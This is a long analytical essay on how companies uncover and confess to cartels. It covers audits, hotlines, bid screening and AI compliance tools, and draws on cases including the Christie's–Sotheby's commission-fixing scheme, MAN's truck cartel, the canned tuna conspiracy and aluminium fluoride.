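An antitrust audit can uncover a cartel even if no employee reports it. Lawyers go through emails, documents and telephone records in the parts of the firm that set prices, ideally without warning. Stephan recommends outside lawyers because they have not picked up the habits of the division they are examining. In Europe, their advice is also legally privileged, while advice from in-house competition lawyers generally is not.

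William Kolasky, then a US antitrust official, listed warning signs for auditors, including regular sales between competitors, unusually stable market shares, callers who refuse to identify themselves and copies of competitors' price announcements in the firm's files. In air cargo, the telephone records alone might have been enough to expose the cartel. An auditor could have marked the dates when the fuel index approached a trigger point and checked whether calls to other airlines clustered around them. Airlines have many lawful reasons to talk to each other, such as sharing capacity on routes, but the timing of those calls should not follow the price of jet fuel.

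Auditors can examine only the evidence that conspirators leave behind. Cartel members have used private email accounts and unregistered phones, claimed their travel costs in cash, and destroyed papers straight after meetings. In the graphite electrodes cartel, they gave the companies code names such as "BMW" and "Pinot". The Commission found so few documents in the carbonless paper case that it could not be certain all the members had stopped colluding.

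Supervising meetings in person can fail too. Kolasky recalled an executive whose company sent someone to supervise his meeting with a foreign competitor. The executive and his counterpart exchanged business cards and pleasantries as if they had never met, but they had been playing golf and fixing prices together for years.

Stephan concluded in 2009 that there was little evidence of audits uncovering secretive cartels. But his examples suggest that many conspirators are careless. In a British case about the prices of Hasbro toys, someone warned by email to "never put anything in writing, it's highly illegal". In a case about school fees, someone asked by email for confidentiality "so we aren't accused of being a cartel". A simple keyword search would have found both emails. A clean audit can falsely reassure the board, because it may only mean that the conspirators were careful.

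A hotline can expose a cartel that left no documents if someone outside the inner circle knows about it and is willing to report it. Secretaries and junior sales staff are the most likely to call, but Stephan doubts that many will report their own bosses, and some cartels deliberately keep administrative staff out of their communications. Since he wrote, the United States has passed the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2019, which protects employees, contractors and agents who report violations to their employer or the federal government. Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2021) argues that the Act gives companies a strong reason to build internal channels that people trust.

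The anonymous memo on O'Brien's desk served the same purpose as a hotline report, but the company did not act quickly even though the memo had reached the right person.

### Screening prices and bids

Statistical screening looks for the effects of a cartel rather than the people in it. One common test measures how widely bids are spread. Suppose three firms bid 88, 100 and 118 for a contract. The average is 102 and the standard deviation is about 15, or roughly 15 percent of the average. If the same firms later bid 100, 102 and 104, the average is unchanged but the standard deviation is only about 2 percent of it. The losers may have deliberately bid too high to win, or all three firms may now buy materials from the same supplier at the same price.

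Cartels are rare, so most alarms from a screen will probably be false. For example, a company might screen 1,000 tenders, 10 of them rigged, with a test that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It would get about 58 alarms, of which only 8 would be real. A legal department can review 58 tenders, so the screen is still useful, but each alarm is little more than a reason to start a review.

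Turner compared air cargo surcharges before and after the raids and found that, even after allowing for fuel costs, they were higher afterwards and still closely matched the cartel's formula. He concludes that the airlines had moved from explicit to tacit collusion, in which each follows the pattern without any agreement. A screen for parallel surcharges would therefore have flagged the airlines both during and after the cartel, but only the first flag would have led to evidence of secret calls. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, has argued more generally that parallel pricing should not automatically count as evidence of wrongdoing.

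Unlike an authority, a firm can check its suspicions against the emails and calendars that go with its own bids, and it can ask the manager why a price changed. But it usually knows much less about its competitors' bids than a public buyer does, so some patterns, such as firms taking turns to win, are harder for it to see.

### Firms that screen themselves with AI

Under guidance from 2019, American enforcers ask whether companies use screens and tools that monitor communications, and the European Commission recommends monitoring to firms that bid for contracts. Companies seem to have been slow to follow. Morgan Lewis' *Analytics and Whistleblowers Are Transforming Cartel Detection* (2026) reports that many still rely mainly on passive antitrust training. The law firm advises companies in high-risk industries, such as those with few competitors or a standardised product, to consider software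 similar to what the authorities use, including tools that look for suspicious patterns in bidding data.

JD Supra's *Artificial Intelligence in the Compliance Function* reports a survey in which 36 percent of respondents used AI for both compliance and investigations, and another 26 percent used it for compliance alone. Among listed companies, 44 percent used it for both, compared with 23 percent of private ones. These figures cover all kinds of compliance work, so the share of firms that use AI to look for cartels is probably much lower.

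The best-documented company system in this area is BrewRight, software that the brewer AB InBev developed to find bribery risks rather than cartels when it was buying a rival, SABMiller. AB InBev later extended it to more than 50 markets. The software combines accounting and compliance data and flags unusual patterns. The same approach could work on bids and prices, and the OECD cites it as a model, but public examples of a company finding its own cartel this way are hard to find.

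AI should help most with reading messages, because a lawyer conducting an audit can read only a sample of a division's emails, while software can read all of them. The software can also pick out conversations with competitors that don't contain any of the obvious keywords, although it can't read messages sent from private phones.

Some of these products may even make discovery harder. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dark Side of Computational Antitrust* discusses Lexverify, a tool that warns employees about risky wording before they send an email. An honest employee may learn from the warning, but a dishonest one can delete the sentence and phone instead, so the next audit will find nothing.

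Competition authorities are also investing in screening. According to Financier Worldwide's *Cartel hunt*, the UK's authority said in March 2026 that it had invested heavily in its ability to use AI, including AI agents, to detect breaches of the law. Its Danish counterpart has a machine-learning tool that screens bids. If these systems work, authorities are more likely to uncover a cartel without a confession, and a company that isn't searching its own data has less time to find a cartel before they do.

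### Stephan's case against compliance programmes

Stephan argues that compliance programmes fail because the people who run cartels generally know they are breaking the law, go to great lengths to hide it, and tend to be senior.

His evidence for the first claim comes from what conspirators wrote and said when they thought it would stay secret. It includes the emails about toys and school fees, and the FBI's secret films of the cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, in which executives ridiculed the competition authorities and their own customers. Members of the graphite electrodes cartel carried on for about a year after the Commission had begun investigating them, so a seminar would probably have taught them little.

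Stephan lists the job titles of employees involved in 40 international cartels. They are often more senior than the sales and marketing managers emphasised in the OECD's summary of his work. Only eight of the entries consist entirely of sales, marketing, product, account or project managers. The rest include more senior people such as general managers, divisional presidents and, in a surprising number of cases, chief executives. Such people can underfund a compliance programme or keep it as a façade.

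The worst example is the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. When US prosecutors caught it fixing the price of citric acid, some of its executives also knew about its larger cartel in vitamins. They could have ended that cartel and confessed, but they arranged for false statements to the authorities and kept leading it while the company was pleading guilty in the citric acid case.

Stephan adds that training can backfire where the law punishes only companies, because it can teach managers that the firm will pay a fine in ten years' time and that little will happen to them personally. British Airways promoted one executive who was awaiting trial over passenger fuel surcharges. Stephan proposes prison for individuals, with immunity for those who come forward, so that each conspirator has a personal reason to confess before the others do.

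Stephan's sample consists of prosecuted cartels, a limitation he could not easily avoid, so it contains no case in which training stopped a cartel from forming. We can use it to study how programmes fail, but not to estimate how often. The sample includes air cargo, where the listed employees are a director of sales and marketing and a commercial general manager. Stephan wrote before Bergman and Sokol published their account of how Lufthansa discovered the cartel.

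Others share Stephan's doubts about how much control firms have over such people. Sokol's *Cartels, Corporate Compliance, and What Practitioners Really Think About Enforcement* (2012) draws on a survey of US antitrust practitioners, and interviews with them, about how their cartel clients behave. Jaspers cites it to show that firms may struggle to control and monitor rogue employees, but notes that Sokol did not speak to cartel members and covered only the United States. Practitioners may also overestimate the problem, because their cartel clients are mostly firms whose programmes have failed, though they know the inner workings of far more firms than a single case study covers.

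### Finding a cartel without preventing it

Stephan is persuasive about prevention, but detection is easier because it doesn't require changing the minds of the people who want the cartel. Even after years of failure, a programme can find a cartel if one employee is willing to talk or someone forgot to destroy a document.

Compliance work also needs to succeed in only one of the firms. If each member's programme has a 5 percent chance of finding the cartel, then with 20 members the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With three members it is about 14 percent. The real odds are probably lower, because the calculation assumes the programmes are independent, whereas those copied from the same template tend to miss the same things. But the calculation helps to explain why compliance work might expose a cartel like air cargo, in which staff at head offices and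 local stations around the world rang each other, and miss a pact between three chief executives.

The conspirators' seniority matters less for detection too, as long as the programme reports to someone above them. Heads of divisions or subsidiaries ran most of the cartels in Stephan's table, and a parent company's lawyers can investigate a subsidiary without asking its management for permission. Lufthansa Cargo was such a subsidiary. If the parent's chief executive is involved, though, a better email filter will not help, because the report has to reach independent directors.

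Companies also have a reason to look for their own cartels because they can win immunity if they find one early enough. The US Department of Justice made this argument in a speech years ago, saying that the amnesty programme "substantially increases the importance" of effective compliance. The Commission has consistently refused to reduce fines for companies that had a compliance programme, which Stephan counts as a reason not to bother with one, but these companies can still win immunity.

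All of this assumes that the company reports what it finds. The OECD describes lawyers' advice that a firm may do better to prepare a leniency application but hold it back and wait to see whether the authorities investigate. Under German policy, a compliance programme generally counts as effective, and earns a lower fine, only if it led the company to both detect and report the infringement. Lufthansa's programme would meet that test, even though it took nearly six years.

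## Christie's and MAN: discovery under new management

A compliance programme could have done little at Christie's, the London auction house, because its chief executive, Christopher Davidge, was in the cartel. He spent much of the 1990s fixing commissions with Sotheby's, Christie's only serious rival, and the company's lawyers received his records of the scheme only after he had lost his job. The German truck maker MAN also confessed to a cartel soon after its leadership changed. The explanation that new managers found and reported what their predecessors hid is about half right for Christie's and mostly a guess for MAN.

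### A secret between four people

Auction houses charge buyers a premium and sellers a commission. During the art slump of the early 1990s, sellers of valuable items used competition between Christie's and Sotheby's to negotiate lower commissions, and sometimes paid none. The European Commission's 2002 decision on the case, *Fine Art Auction Houses*, cites an estimate that the two houses held about 90 percent of the world market.

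The US Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellee United States of America*, which defended the conviction of Sotheby's chairman, Alfred Taubman, gives the most detailed account of the conspiracy. Taubman met Anthony Tennant, the incoming chairman of Christie's, at least a dozen times between 1993 and 1996. After breakfast with Taubman on 30 April 1993, Tennant gave Davidge three pages of notes on their agreement and advised him to keep it "to the four of us". The fourth was Diana Brooks, who became Sotheby's chief executive the following year. The chairmen left the details to Davidge and Brooks.

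Working out the details took nearly two years. In February 1995 Brooks picked Davidge up at Kennedy Airport and drove to the nearest parking lot, where he showed her a new scale of sellers' commissions. The rates were non-negotiable and ran from 10 percent down to 2 percent for the largest sellers. Christie's announced the scale on 9 March, and Sotheby's announced a similar one on 13 April. The houses exchanged lists of the sellers they had exempted so that each could check that the other wasn't cheating.

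Sotheby's board approved the change but had little chance of discovering the real reason for it. One director asked whether it might be better to wait, and was told that senior management had analysed the matter and wanted to act as soon as possible. A director who knew nothing about the parking lot would probably have found that reasonable.

### How Davidge's file reached the lawyers

The Justice Department convened a grand jury in May 1997 and subpoenaed documents from both houses. Davidge's papers did not come to light. The investigation then seemed to go quiet, according to Tully's *What Price Collusion?* (2000), a report in the magazine *Art & Auction*. A dealer also involved in the inquiry told Tully, "I never heard another word".

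In May 1998 the French businessman François Pinault bought Christie's through his company Artémis. Tennant left the board that year, but Davidge stayed on as chief executive. Towards the end of 1999 Artémis decided to end Davidge's contract, for reasons the European Commission describes as "apparently unconnected" with the antitrust case.

Davidge signed a severance agreement on 24 December. *In re Auction Houses Antitrust Litigation* (Kaplan, 2000), a ruling in the customers' lawsuits, describes its terms. Christie's would pay him £5 million if he met his obligations, which included giving the company any information it required and cooperating in "any ongoing investigations or enquiries". Any careful lawyer would have asked for the same from a chief executive who was leaving in the middle of a grand jury investigation, so the clause does not show that Artémis suspected him.

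Davidge's American lawyers then sent the company's lawyers a file of about 460 pages. By their account, he had compiled it to prepare for a meeting with his own legal advisers. The file included Tennant's notes of the April 1993 breakfast.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | Grand jury investigation begins in New York |
| May 1998 | Artémis buys Christie's |
| 24 December 1999 | Davidge signs his severance agreement |
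| Late December 1999 or January 2000 | Christie's lawyers receive the file and pass it to the Justice Department, apparently the next day |
| 24 January 2000 | Christie's approaches the European Commission |
| 26 January 2000 | Christie's receives conditional immunity in the United States |
| 4 February 2000 | Sotheby's telephones the European Commission |
| 6 November 2000 | Sotheby's applies to the Commission for leniency |

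If Christie's discovered the cartel when the file arrived, it took at most a month to apply for leniency in Europe, and American prosecutors had the evidence within about a day. Stolt-Nielsen took ten months. But Christie's had much less choice, because the 1997 subpoenas were still in force and covered the file, so its lawyers had to hand the papers over whether or not the company wanted to confess.

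Christie's chose to ask for amnesty and to approach Brussels, where nobody was investigating. The Commission gave it full immunity partly because the cartel "might not have been disclosed" without Davidge's documents. But Christie's gave up less by confessing there than it seems, since the Commission would probably have noticed an American case against the world's two largest auction houses before long.

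Immunity saved Christie's a European fine of about €42 million. Sotheby's paid €20.4 million in Europe, after a 40 percent reduction for cooperating, and $45 million in the United States. The two houses also split a $512 million settlement with their customers, where immunity did not help Christie's.

### What the change of owner contributed

In its public statement of 28 January 2000, which Tully quotes, Christie's said that its new owner and "new senior management" had "recently become aware" of relevant information and disclosed it immediately. The statement makes the change of owner sound more important than it was. Artémis had owned the company for about 19 months before Davidge left, and it had reason to ask about the investigation, which newspapers had reported in 1997. The cartel stayed hidden during that time, presumably because Davidge, who was best placed to answer questions about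 commissions, had fixed them himself.

Artémis helped expose the cartel mainly by removing Davidge, the chief executive. It had the power to dismiss him and no part in what he was concealing. After he left, he could no longer control how the company responded to the investigation, and a £5 million payment depended on his cooperation. Artémis had no auction house of its own to compare with Christie's, as a buyer merging two rival businesses would.

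Even then, the company got the evidence from a conspirator, not from its own search. Davidge's motives are unclear. The money may have been enough, but he also faced possible prosecution without an employer to protect him. Tully cites a London newspaper report that Davidge was negotiating a personal amnesty. The file could have helped him get it, but less so if Sotheby's or Brooks had talked first.

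New management was also probably not the first to know. The Irish Times' *Spotlight in auction price-fix scandal now on Christie's* describes a January 1995 memo in which Christie's chairman for the Americas expressed dismay at the arrangement with Sotheby's. In December 1997 Lord Hindlip, the chairman of Christie's, assured Davidge in writing that the company would honour his severance terms even if he faced antitrust charges, but added that he was sure there was nothing to worry about. Hindlip's memo could be an innocent attempt to reassure a colleague under investigation, but the 1995 memo is harder to explain innocently, if the newspaper describes it correctly.

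Taubman's lawyers also said that other documents showed a former in-house counsel and two board members had known about the dealings too. This claim needs some caution, because the lawyers were defending Taubman by attacking the company that had accused him. But if the counsel did know, Christie's discovered the cartel years before it confessed, by the definition applied to Stolt-Nielsen, and it would probably have lost its amnesty under the 2022 promptness rule.

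### MAN and the truck cartel

In 2009 prosecutors in Munich were investigating whether MAN's staff had bribed customers to buy trucks and buses, and the chief executive left that November. In September 2010 MAN applied to the European Commission for immunity over a cartel among Europe's largest truck makers, which had coordinated list prices since 1997. When the Commission fined four of the other truck makers about €2.9 billion in 2016, immunity saved MAN about €1.2 billion.

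The scandal may well have removed the old leaders and led the new ones to order a clean-up that uncovered the cartel, but this is only an inference from the timing of these events. We cannot tell from the dates who found the cartel, what gave it away, or whether the new leaders were the ones who decided to confess.

MAN applied for leniency about ten months after its chief executive left, so something other than the change in management may have prompted the application. By September 2010 Britain's Office of Fair Trading was also looking into truck makers. MAN's lawyers may have found the cartel during the bribery inquiry, or gone looking for it because an authority had started asking questions, or both. MAN is therefore not a confirmed case of discovery by new management.

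### How a firm investigates itself

When a firm suspects a crime, its board usually hires outside lawyers and decides whom they report to. The lawyers should report to directors who could not have been involved, because otherwise a suspect may supervise the inquiry, as Cooperman did at Stolt-Nielsen.

The lawyers then preserve the evidence. They copy the suspects' mailboxes, laptops and phones, ideally before the suspects hear about the inquiry, and have the IT department switch off automatic deletion. Other staff receive written instructions to keep their records. Paper is easier to forget, but the most damaging documents in both the tanker and the auction cases were on paper, and copying the company's email server would not have captured them.

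To search what they have preserved, the lawyers choose a group of employees, a range of dates and a list of terms, such as the names and email domains of competitors. This works badly if people use other names. Tully, in *The Taubman Trial*, his diary of the court case, reports that prosecutors found Tennant in the calendars kept by Taubman's staff as "Sir A", "Tony", a "gentleman" and, once, four asterisks. A search for "Tennant" would have missed all of these. (The defence later established that Taubman had not asked for code names. One assistant said that she was protecting his privacy.)

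It is usually better to check calendars, flights and expense claims against the dates of price changes, as with the air cargo phone calls. Christie's and Sotheby's announced nearly identical commission scales within five weeks of each other. An investigator at either house could have started from those announcements and checked where the chief executive had been in the month before, which would have turned up a very short trip to New York.

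Interviews normally start with less involved staff, such as assistants and junior salespeople, and end with the suspects, once the lawyers know the documents well enough to notice a false answer. But only the author can explain some documents. Taubman's lawyers sent Christie's written questions about Davidge's notes, including what the abbreviations stood for and whom words like "our" and "her" referred to. Christie's replied that only Davidge knew, and that he no longer worked there. It had asked him, and he had refused because he feared incriminating himself.

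Judge Kaplan was unimpressed, because Davidge had promised to provide information and Christie's had not threatened to withhold the £2 million or more it still owed him, or to stop paying his legal costs. Kaplan saw reason to think that Davidge's silence suited the company, and ordered it to answer in full, including with what Davidge knew. A firm that wants a departing manager's help should therefore hold back some of the money until it has what it needs, and be willing to refuse payment if the manager doesn't cooperate.

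Legal privilege complicates the interviews. It lets a company keep confidential what its lawyers and employees say to each other for the purpose of legal advice. In the United States this protection belongs to the company, so its lawyers begin an interview by explaining that they do not represent the employee and that the company may later pass on what the employee tells them. This explanation, called an *Upjohn* warning after a 1981 Supreme Court case, is fair to employees but gives guilty ones a good reason to stop talking.

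Privilege covers the conversation but not the underlying facts. Tennant's notes from 1993 did not become privileged when a lawyer collected them. A record of an interview about those notes might be, which is why people suing a company often want the internal report most of all. Taubman's lawyers tried to get Christie's report, which contained interviews with top executives, but the company resisted. It did give the European Commission partly redacted interview notes in September 2001. A leniency applicant has to tell the authority enough to keep its immunity, but anything it writes down may later help its customers sue.

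### Amnesties for employees who speak

If searching and interviewing don't produce enough, a firm can offer its employees an amnesty, promising not to dismiss or sue those who report what they know by a certain date. ThyssenKrupp, the German steel and engineering group, did this for two months in the spring of 2013, after several cartel cases, including one over railway track. Siemens had made a similar offer during its bribery scandal in 2007, though not to its most senior managers.

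An employer's amnesty is much weaker than immunity from an authority, because a company cannot stop a prosecutor from charging anyone. It appeals most to employees who fear losing their jobs more than going to prison, which probably includes many of the junior people who saw part of a cartel without running it. The deadline also encourages them to come forward, because each may wonder whether a colleague will speak first.

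Senior managers are a harder problem. They know the most, but letting them keep their jobs may look like a reward for the worst offenders and could teach other staff to wait for the next amnesty. If the firm excludes them from the amnesty, the people who could explain the cartel have a strong reason to stay quiet. A firm could compromise by promising not to sue senior managers while keeping the right to dismiss them.

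An amnesty notice sent to thousands of employees will soon reach the firm's competitors, and a competitor involved in a cartel may then confess first. A firm that already has a specific suspicion should therefore get its marker before it announces anything. An amnesty makes most sense when the firm has no particular suspicion and wants to find out what other violations exist.

Davidge's severance deal with Christie's worked a little like a personal amnesty, and it damaged the company's credibility. At Taubman's trial, the defence told the jury that Davidge was "being paid $8 million to be a witness". The US Department of Justice answered that the money was severance under his employment contract, that he had received most of it before he testified, and that the amnesty agreement required Christie's only to do its best to secure his full and truthful cooperation.

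An email reported by the Irish Times gave the defence's suspicion some support. In it, Ed Dolman, the new chief executive, wrote that he expected Davidge to be candid with the department and to be paid in full. He added that the company's outside attorney presumed the agreement was "subject to" Christie's getting into the amnesty programme. If so, Davidge had a financial interest in giving evidence that helped his old employer. The jury convicted Taubman anyway, and Tully thought the paper trail had persuaded them more than the testimony of Davidge or Brooks. Paying an insider to cooperate is much safer when the insider brings documents from the time, since nobody could have written the 1993 notes to earn a payment in 1999.

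### Why a bribery inquiry can find a cartel

The simplest reason a bribery investigation can uncover a cartel is that the evidence is in the same place. Suppose a firm copies the mailboxes of 200 sales managers to look for bribes. If some of those managers have also been writing to competitors about prices, the lawyers now have those messages. Bribery investigators also examine travel and expenses closely, and an unexplained hotel stay may lead them to a cartel meeting. Once the firm has paid to collect this evidence, a second search for competitors' names costs very little.

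A bribery scandal may also prompt employees who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs to disclose price talks with competitors before anyone asks, especially if an amnesty covers every kind of offence.

A scandal can also change the firm's calculation. In the earlier example, confessing first costs €30 million. If the firm puts the chance of exposure at 10 percent, silence costs it €13 million on average (10 percent of €130 million). If prosecutors in a bribery case then seize its files and the chance rises to 40 percent, the average cost of silence rises to €52 million. The firm would then do better to confess, even if its managers are the same.

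But a bribery inquiry does not automatically uncover a cartel. A bribe involves a payment to a customer or an agent, while a cartel may involve no payments. A reviewer told to look for suspicious commissions could read a friendly message to a rival's sales director and mark it as irrelevant. Truck makers had many innocent reasons to be in touch, including trade fairs and technical standards. So the bribery inquiry at MAN could have exposed the cartel only if somebody was also looking for contact with rivals or an employee spoke up.

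### Do new managers confess more readily?

A new chief executive may be more willing to expose a cartel than one who took part in it. The participant stands to lose their job and reputation when it comes out, while a successor can blame the predecessor and look decisive. A former Christie's employee complained to Tully that the company was "hanging out the old team to dry".

The same example shows how large this effect might be. A new manager who cares only about the firm should confess if the chance of exposure is above about 23 percent. Suppose instead that the person deciding is a conspirator, who would face personal consequences after either a confession or exposure and minds them as much as a €100 million loss to the firm. Confessing is then equivalent to a certain loss of €130 million, and staying silent to a loss of €230 million if the cartel is exposed. The threshold rises to about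 57 percent (130/230).

Protecting individuals who confess narrows the gap between the conspirator's threshold and the new manager's. If prison is part of what the conspirator fears, and confessing removes that risk, the personal cost of confessing might fall to €40 million while the cost of being caught stays at €100 million. The conspirator's threshold then drops to about 30 percent (70/230), close to the new manager's. In the auction case, Taubman was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and fined $7.5 million, while Brooks, who testified against him, got six months of house arrest. New managers should therefore make less difference in the United States than under European Commission rules, which punish only the firm.

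New managers have their own reasons to stay quiet. They would have to deal with the fines and lawsuits, and they may need the guilty sales staff to keep the business running. Reporting also becomes harder the longer they wait. A chief executive who learns of a cartel in the first month and reports it immediately is seen as a reformer, but after two years would have to explain the delay. If new managers do report cartels more readily, the effect should be strongest soon after they find out.

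New managers can also lack the facts about a cartel they had no part in. Taubman and Brooks resigned from their posts at Sotheby's in February 2000, and the company appointed a new chairman and chief executive. In June it told the European Commission that it could neither confirm nor deny the charges. It had no access to the evidence in American hands, and the two people who could have explained what happened had stepped down and were under investigation. Sotheby's applied for leniency only in November, more than eight months after the change in management.

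There were other reasons for the delay. Christie's was already first in the leniency queue, so Sotheby's had less to gain from hurrying, and it was negotiating a plea in the United States. Taubman also still controlled a majority of the votes, which may have limited the new management's freedom to act. Even so, although both houses had replaced a guilty chief executive, only Christie's had received a file from its former chief executive.

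The other difficulty is that a crisis may cause both the change of management and the discovery. Comparing the firms discussed so far gives the personal-blame theory rather little support.

| Firm | New top management before it confessed? | Outside pressure before it confessed? |
|---|---|---|
| Christie's | Yes | Yes, a grand jury investigation |
| Sotheby's | Yes | Yes, its rival's confession |
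| MAN | Yes | Yes, a bribery scandal and perhaps the British inquiry |
| Stolt-Nielsen | No, a founder of the cartel still chaired the tanker business | Yes, a lawsuit and a newspaper article |
| Lufthansa | None known | None known |

Every firm in the table that changed its management was also under outside pressure. Stolt-Nielsen confessed under pressure without changing its management, which suggests that pressure can be enough to prompt a confession. There may be firms where new managers found and reported a cartel without such pressure, but five cases chosen because they are well known can't show how common such firms are. A better test would be whether firms whose chief executives left for routine reasons, such as retirement, confessed more often in the following year than similar firms that kept theirs.

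Davidge's dismissal comes closest to that test, if the Commission is right that it had nothing to do with antitrust. But the grand jury had been sitting for more than two years by then, and he probably would not have prepared a file for his lawyers if nobody had been investigating him. The dismissal explains why the file reached the company, since he might well have kept it to himself if Artémis had not dismissed him.

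## Canned tuna and aluminium fluoride: discovery through mergers

Artémis bought Christie's in 1998 and owned it for 19 months before anyone there reported the cartel. Other mergers give lawyers more reason to read a company's files. In December 2014 the seafood group Thai Union, which owned the American tuna brand Chicken of the Sea, agreed to buy a rival brand, Bumble Bee, for $1.5 billion. Within a year the companies had abandoned the deal and American prosecutors were investigating them for price-fixing. The government probably noticed the evidence before either company reported it.

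Much less is known about the second case, in which the Norwegian chemical producer Boliden Odda confessed to a cartel in aluminium fluoride.

### The tuna cartel

Bumble Bee, StarKist and Chicken of the Sea held about 73 percent of the American market for packaged seafood. *Tuna Tales*, by the Clifford Chance lawyers Cornell and Friel, reports that demand for canned tuna had been falling since 2004 and that by about 2010 a glut of fish was also pushing prices down. The three companies agreed to raise list prices, limit promotions and shrink their cans. Executives who thought a competitor was cheating phoned to complain.

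The companies had many lawful reasons to be in touch, since they packed fish for each other and sat on the same trade bodies. Customers who later sued counted 58 executives implicated in the cartel, about a third of whom had held an executive job at a competitor at some point.

The chief executives of at least two of the companies took part in the cartel. A jury convicted Bumble Bee's chief executive, Christopher Lischewski, in December 2019, and the former chief executive of Chicken of the Sea testified against him under that company's leniency agreement. An employee who reported the cartel to either of them would have been reporting it to a conspirator. The companies' owners, Thai Union for Chicken of the Sea and the London private equity firm Lion Capital for Bumble Bee, were better placed to act, if they didn't already know.

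It may seem odd that two members of a cartel would invite the government to read their files. One possible reason is that the people negotiating the sale knew nothing about it. Another is that those who did know thought it was safely in the past, because the criminal charges cover a period ending in December 2013, a year before the deal. (The customers say that its effects on prices lasted until mid-2015.)

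### What the merger review turned up

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the authorities and wait 30 days. They must also submit the documents they prepared for the deal that discuss competition. If the authority has concerns, it can issue a "second request", a compulsory demand for internal documents and market data that pauses the waiting period until both companies have complied. Officials may also question managers, customers and competitors under oath.

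The tuna deal was an obvious candidate for antitrust scrutiny because it would have combined companies with about 28 and 20 percent of the market, and the Justice Department had blocked StarKist from buying Bumble Bee in 1996.

According to the Department of Justice's *Civil Investigations Uncover Evidence of Criminal Conduct* (2017), the civil lawyers reviewing the merger came across ordinary business documents that seemed to raise criminal concerns. They alerted the department's criminal lawyers, who opened an investigation. On 23 July 2015 news broke that the department had issued subpoenas. Towers reported at the time that Thai Union had suspended the share offering meant to pay for Bumble Bee. The companies gave up the merger in December.

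### Did the government or the company notice first?

Press accounts disagree about what started the investigation. Truthdig's *StarKist to Plead Guilty to Price Fixing* credits executives at Chicken of the Sea with alerting federal investigators. Fortune (2018) credits a lawsuit by a New York food wholesaler, presumably Olean. Olean filed the first customer lawsuit on 3 August 2015, eleven days after the news about the subpoenas, so its lawsuit can't have started the investigation.

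The department has an interest in praising its own staff, but the kind of leniency Chicken of the Sea reportedly sought supports the department's version. Under American policy, Type A leniency is for a company that reports before an investigation has begun, and Type B is for one that reports afterwards and so loses the automatic protection for its employees. According to Samoa News' *Claim surfaces that Thai Union is whistleblower in price-fixing suit*, Olean's lawyers said in late 2015 that they understood Chicken of the Sea to be the Type B applicant. A company that had alerted the government before an investigation began would have asked for Type A.

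This evidence is second-hand, since the lawyers relied on an article by a specialist news service, but the academic paper *Price-Fixing Allegations in the Canned Tuna Industry* also attributes the discovery to the department's standard merger review. Thai Union later confirmed that its American subsidiary had received conditional leniency, but did not say which type. Most likely, the government found the documents, opened an investigation, and then received a confession from Chicken of the Sea.

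The companies' lawyers may still have read the documents first, because lawyers normally review documents before a company submits them in response to a second request. Cornell and Friel advise companies to review thoroughly, even when tempted to hurry, so that they can deal with any problems themselves. A lawyer who had recognised the evidence in time could have asked for a marker before handing anything over. Perhaps the reviewers missed it because they were thinking about the merger, or perhaps they saw it and the client hesitated.

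Each company was also at risk from the other's documents. Type A leniency requires that the department has received no information about the cartel from any other source. If Bumble Bee's files revealed the cartel, Chicken of the Sea would lose its chance of Type A leniency, however carefully it had checked its own files. Merging competitors that have colluded therefore each have a reason to report the cartel before the other does.

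In October 2015, the press reported that Chicken of the Sea had sought leniency. If Thai Union learned of the cartel from the July subpoena, its subsidiary took at most about three months to apply. Thai Union says it was not involved in the conduct, but the customers dispute this.

Chicken of the Sea, which was first to seek leniency, paid no criminal fine, while StarKist paid $100 million, the statutory maximum. Bumble Bee's fine started at $136.2 million under the sentencing guidelines. Prosecutors reduced it to $81.5 million for cooperation and then to $25 million because they feared that a larger fine would bankrupt the company, but it still filed for bankruptcy in November 2019. Customers still sued Chicken of the Sea, although an American leniency recipient that helps the plaintiffs can avoid the usual tripling of damages.

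### Lion Capital's two chances

Lion had examined Bumble Bee as a buyer four years before Thai Union's offer. According to Simpson Thacher's *Antitrust Collusion & Sponsor Liability* (2023), customers later found out that during due diligence, Lion's deal team had noticed analyses suggesting that Bumble Bee could be profitable despite falling demand, because its competitors were predictable and avoided what they saw as one another's markets.

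The analyses were good news for an investor, though an antitrust lawyer might have asked why the competitors' conduct was so favourable. They were weak evidence of a cartel, however, because they may have described lawful parallel conduct. Lion completed the purchase in December 2010, and according to Lischewski's indictment the conspiracy began in about November 2010.

The second warning was much clearer. In January 2012 an anonymous Bumble Bee employee wrote to Eric Lindberg, a partner at Lion, about "emails, meetings, phone calls to competitors suggesting to raise prices". According to SeafoodSource's *Anonymous whistleblower letter critical to Lion Capital’s inclusion in Bumble Bee price-fixing*, the letter accused several executives, including two who later pleaded guilty. Lindberg forwarded it to Lischewski, who told him it was not credible. Lindberg did not try to find the writer or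 send the letter to Bumble Bee's general counsel, as he should have under the firms' usual procedure.

O'Brien had made a similar mistake at Stolt-Nielsen when he took Jansen's memo to Cooperman. Lindberg had less excuse, because the letter complained about the management team that Lischewski led. But it also contained a lot of general abuse ("You purchased a bad can of tuna"), and an owner could have thought a disgruntled employee wrote it.

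If Lindberg was outside the conspiracy and had authority to act for Bumble Bee, the company discovered the cartel in early 2012, while the cartel was still running. Bumble Bee could then have applied for Type A leniency more than three years before the subpoenas. In August 2023 Judge Dana Sabraw ruled that a jury could find that Lion had known about the conspiracy and taken part in it, partly because of how Lion handled the letter. There was also evidence that Lion had met StarKist's owner and may have discussed prices. Lion said it had engaged only in normal investment activities.

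### Aluminium fluoride

Aluminium smelters use aluminium fluoride to lower their operating temperature. In July 2000, producers of the chemical agreed on worldwide target prices and, in some cases, divided up markets. The European Commission (2011) found that the cartel lasted from 12 July to the end of that year and its members checked on one another through bilateral contacts. Boliden Odda received full immunity because it was the first to provide information (European Commission, *Commission fines aluminium fluoride producers € 4.97 million for price fixing cartel*).

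The usual account is that the Swedish metals group Boliden acquired this producer from Outokumpu, a Finnish competitor, and that the application followed in 2005. The two groups notified a transaction between them to the European Commission on 5 November 2003, according to the Commission's *Case No COMP/M.3284* (2003), and received clearance on 8 December.

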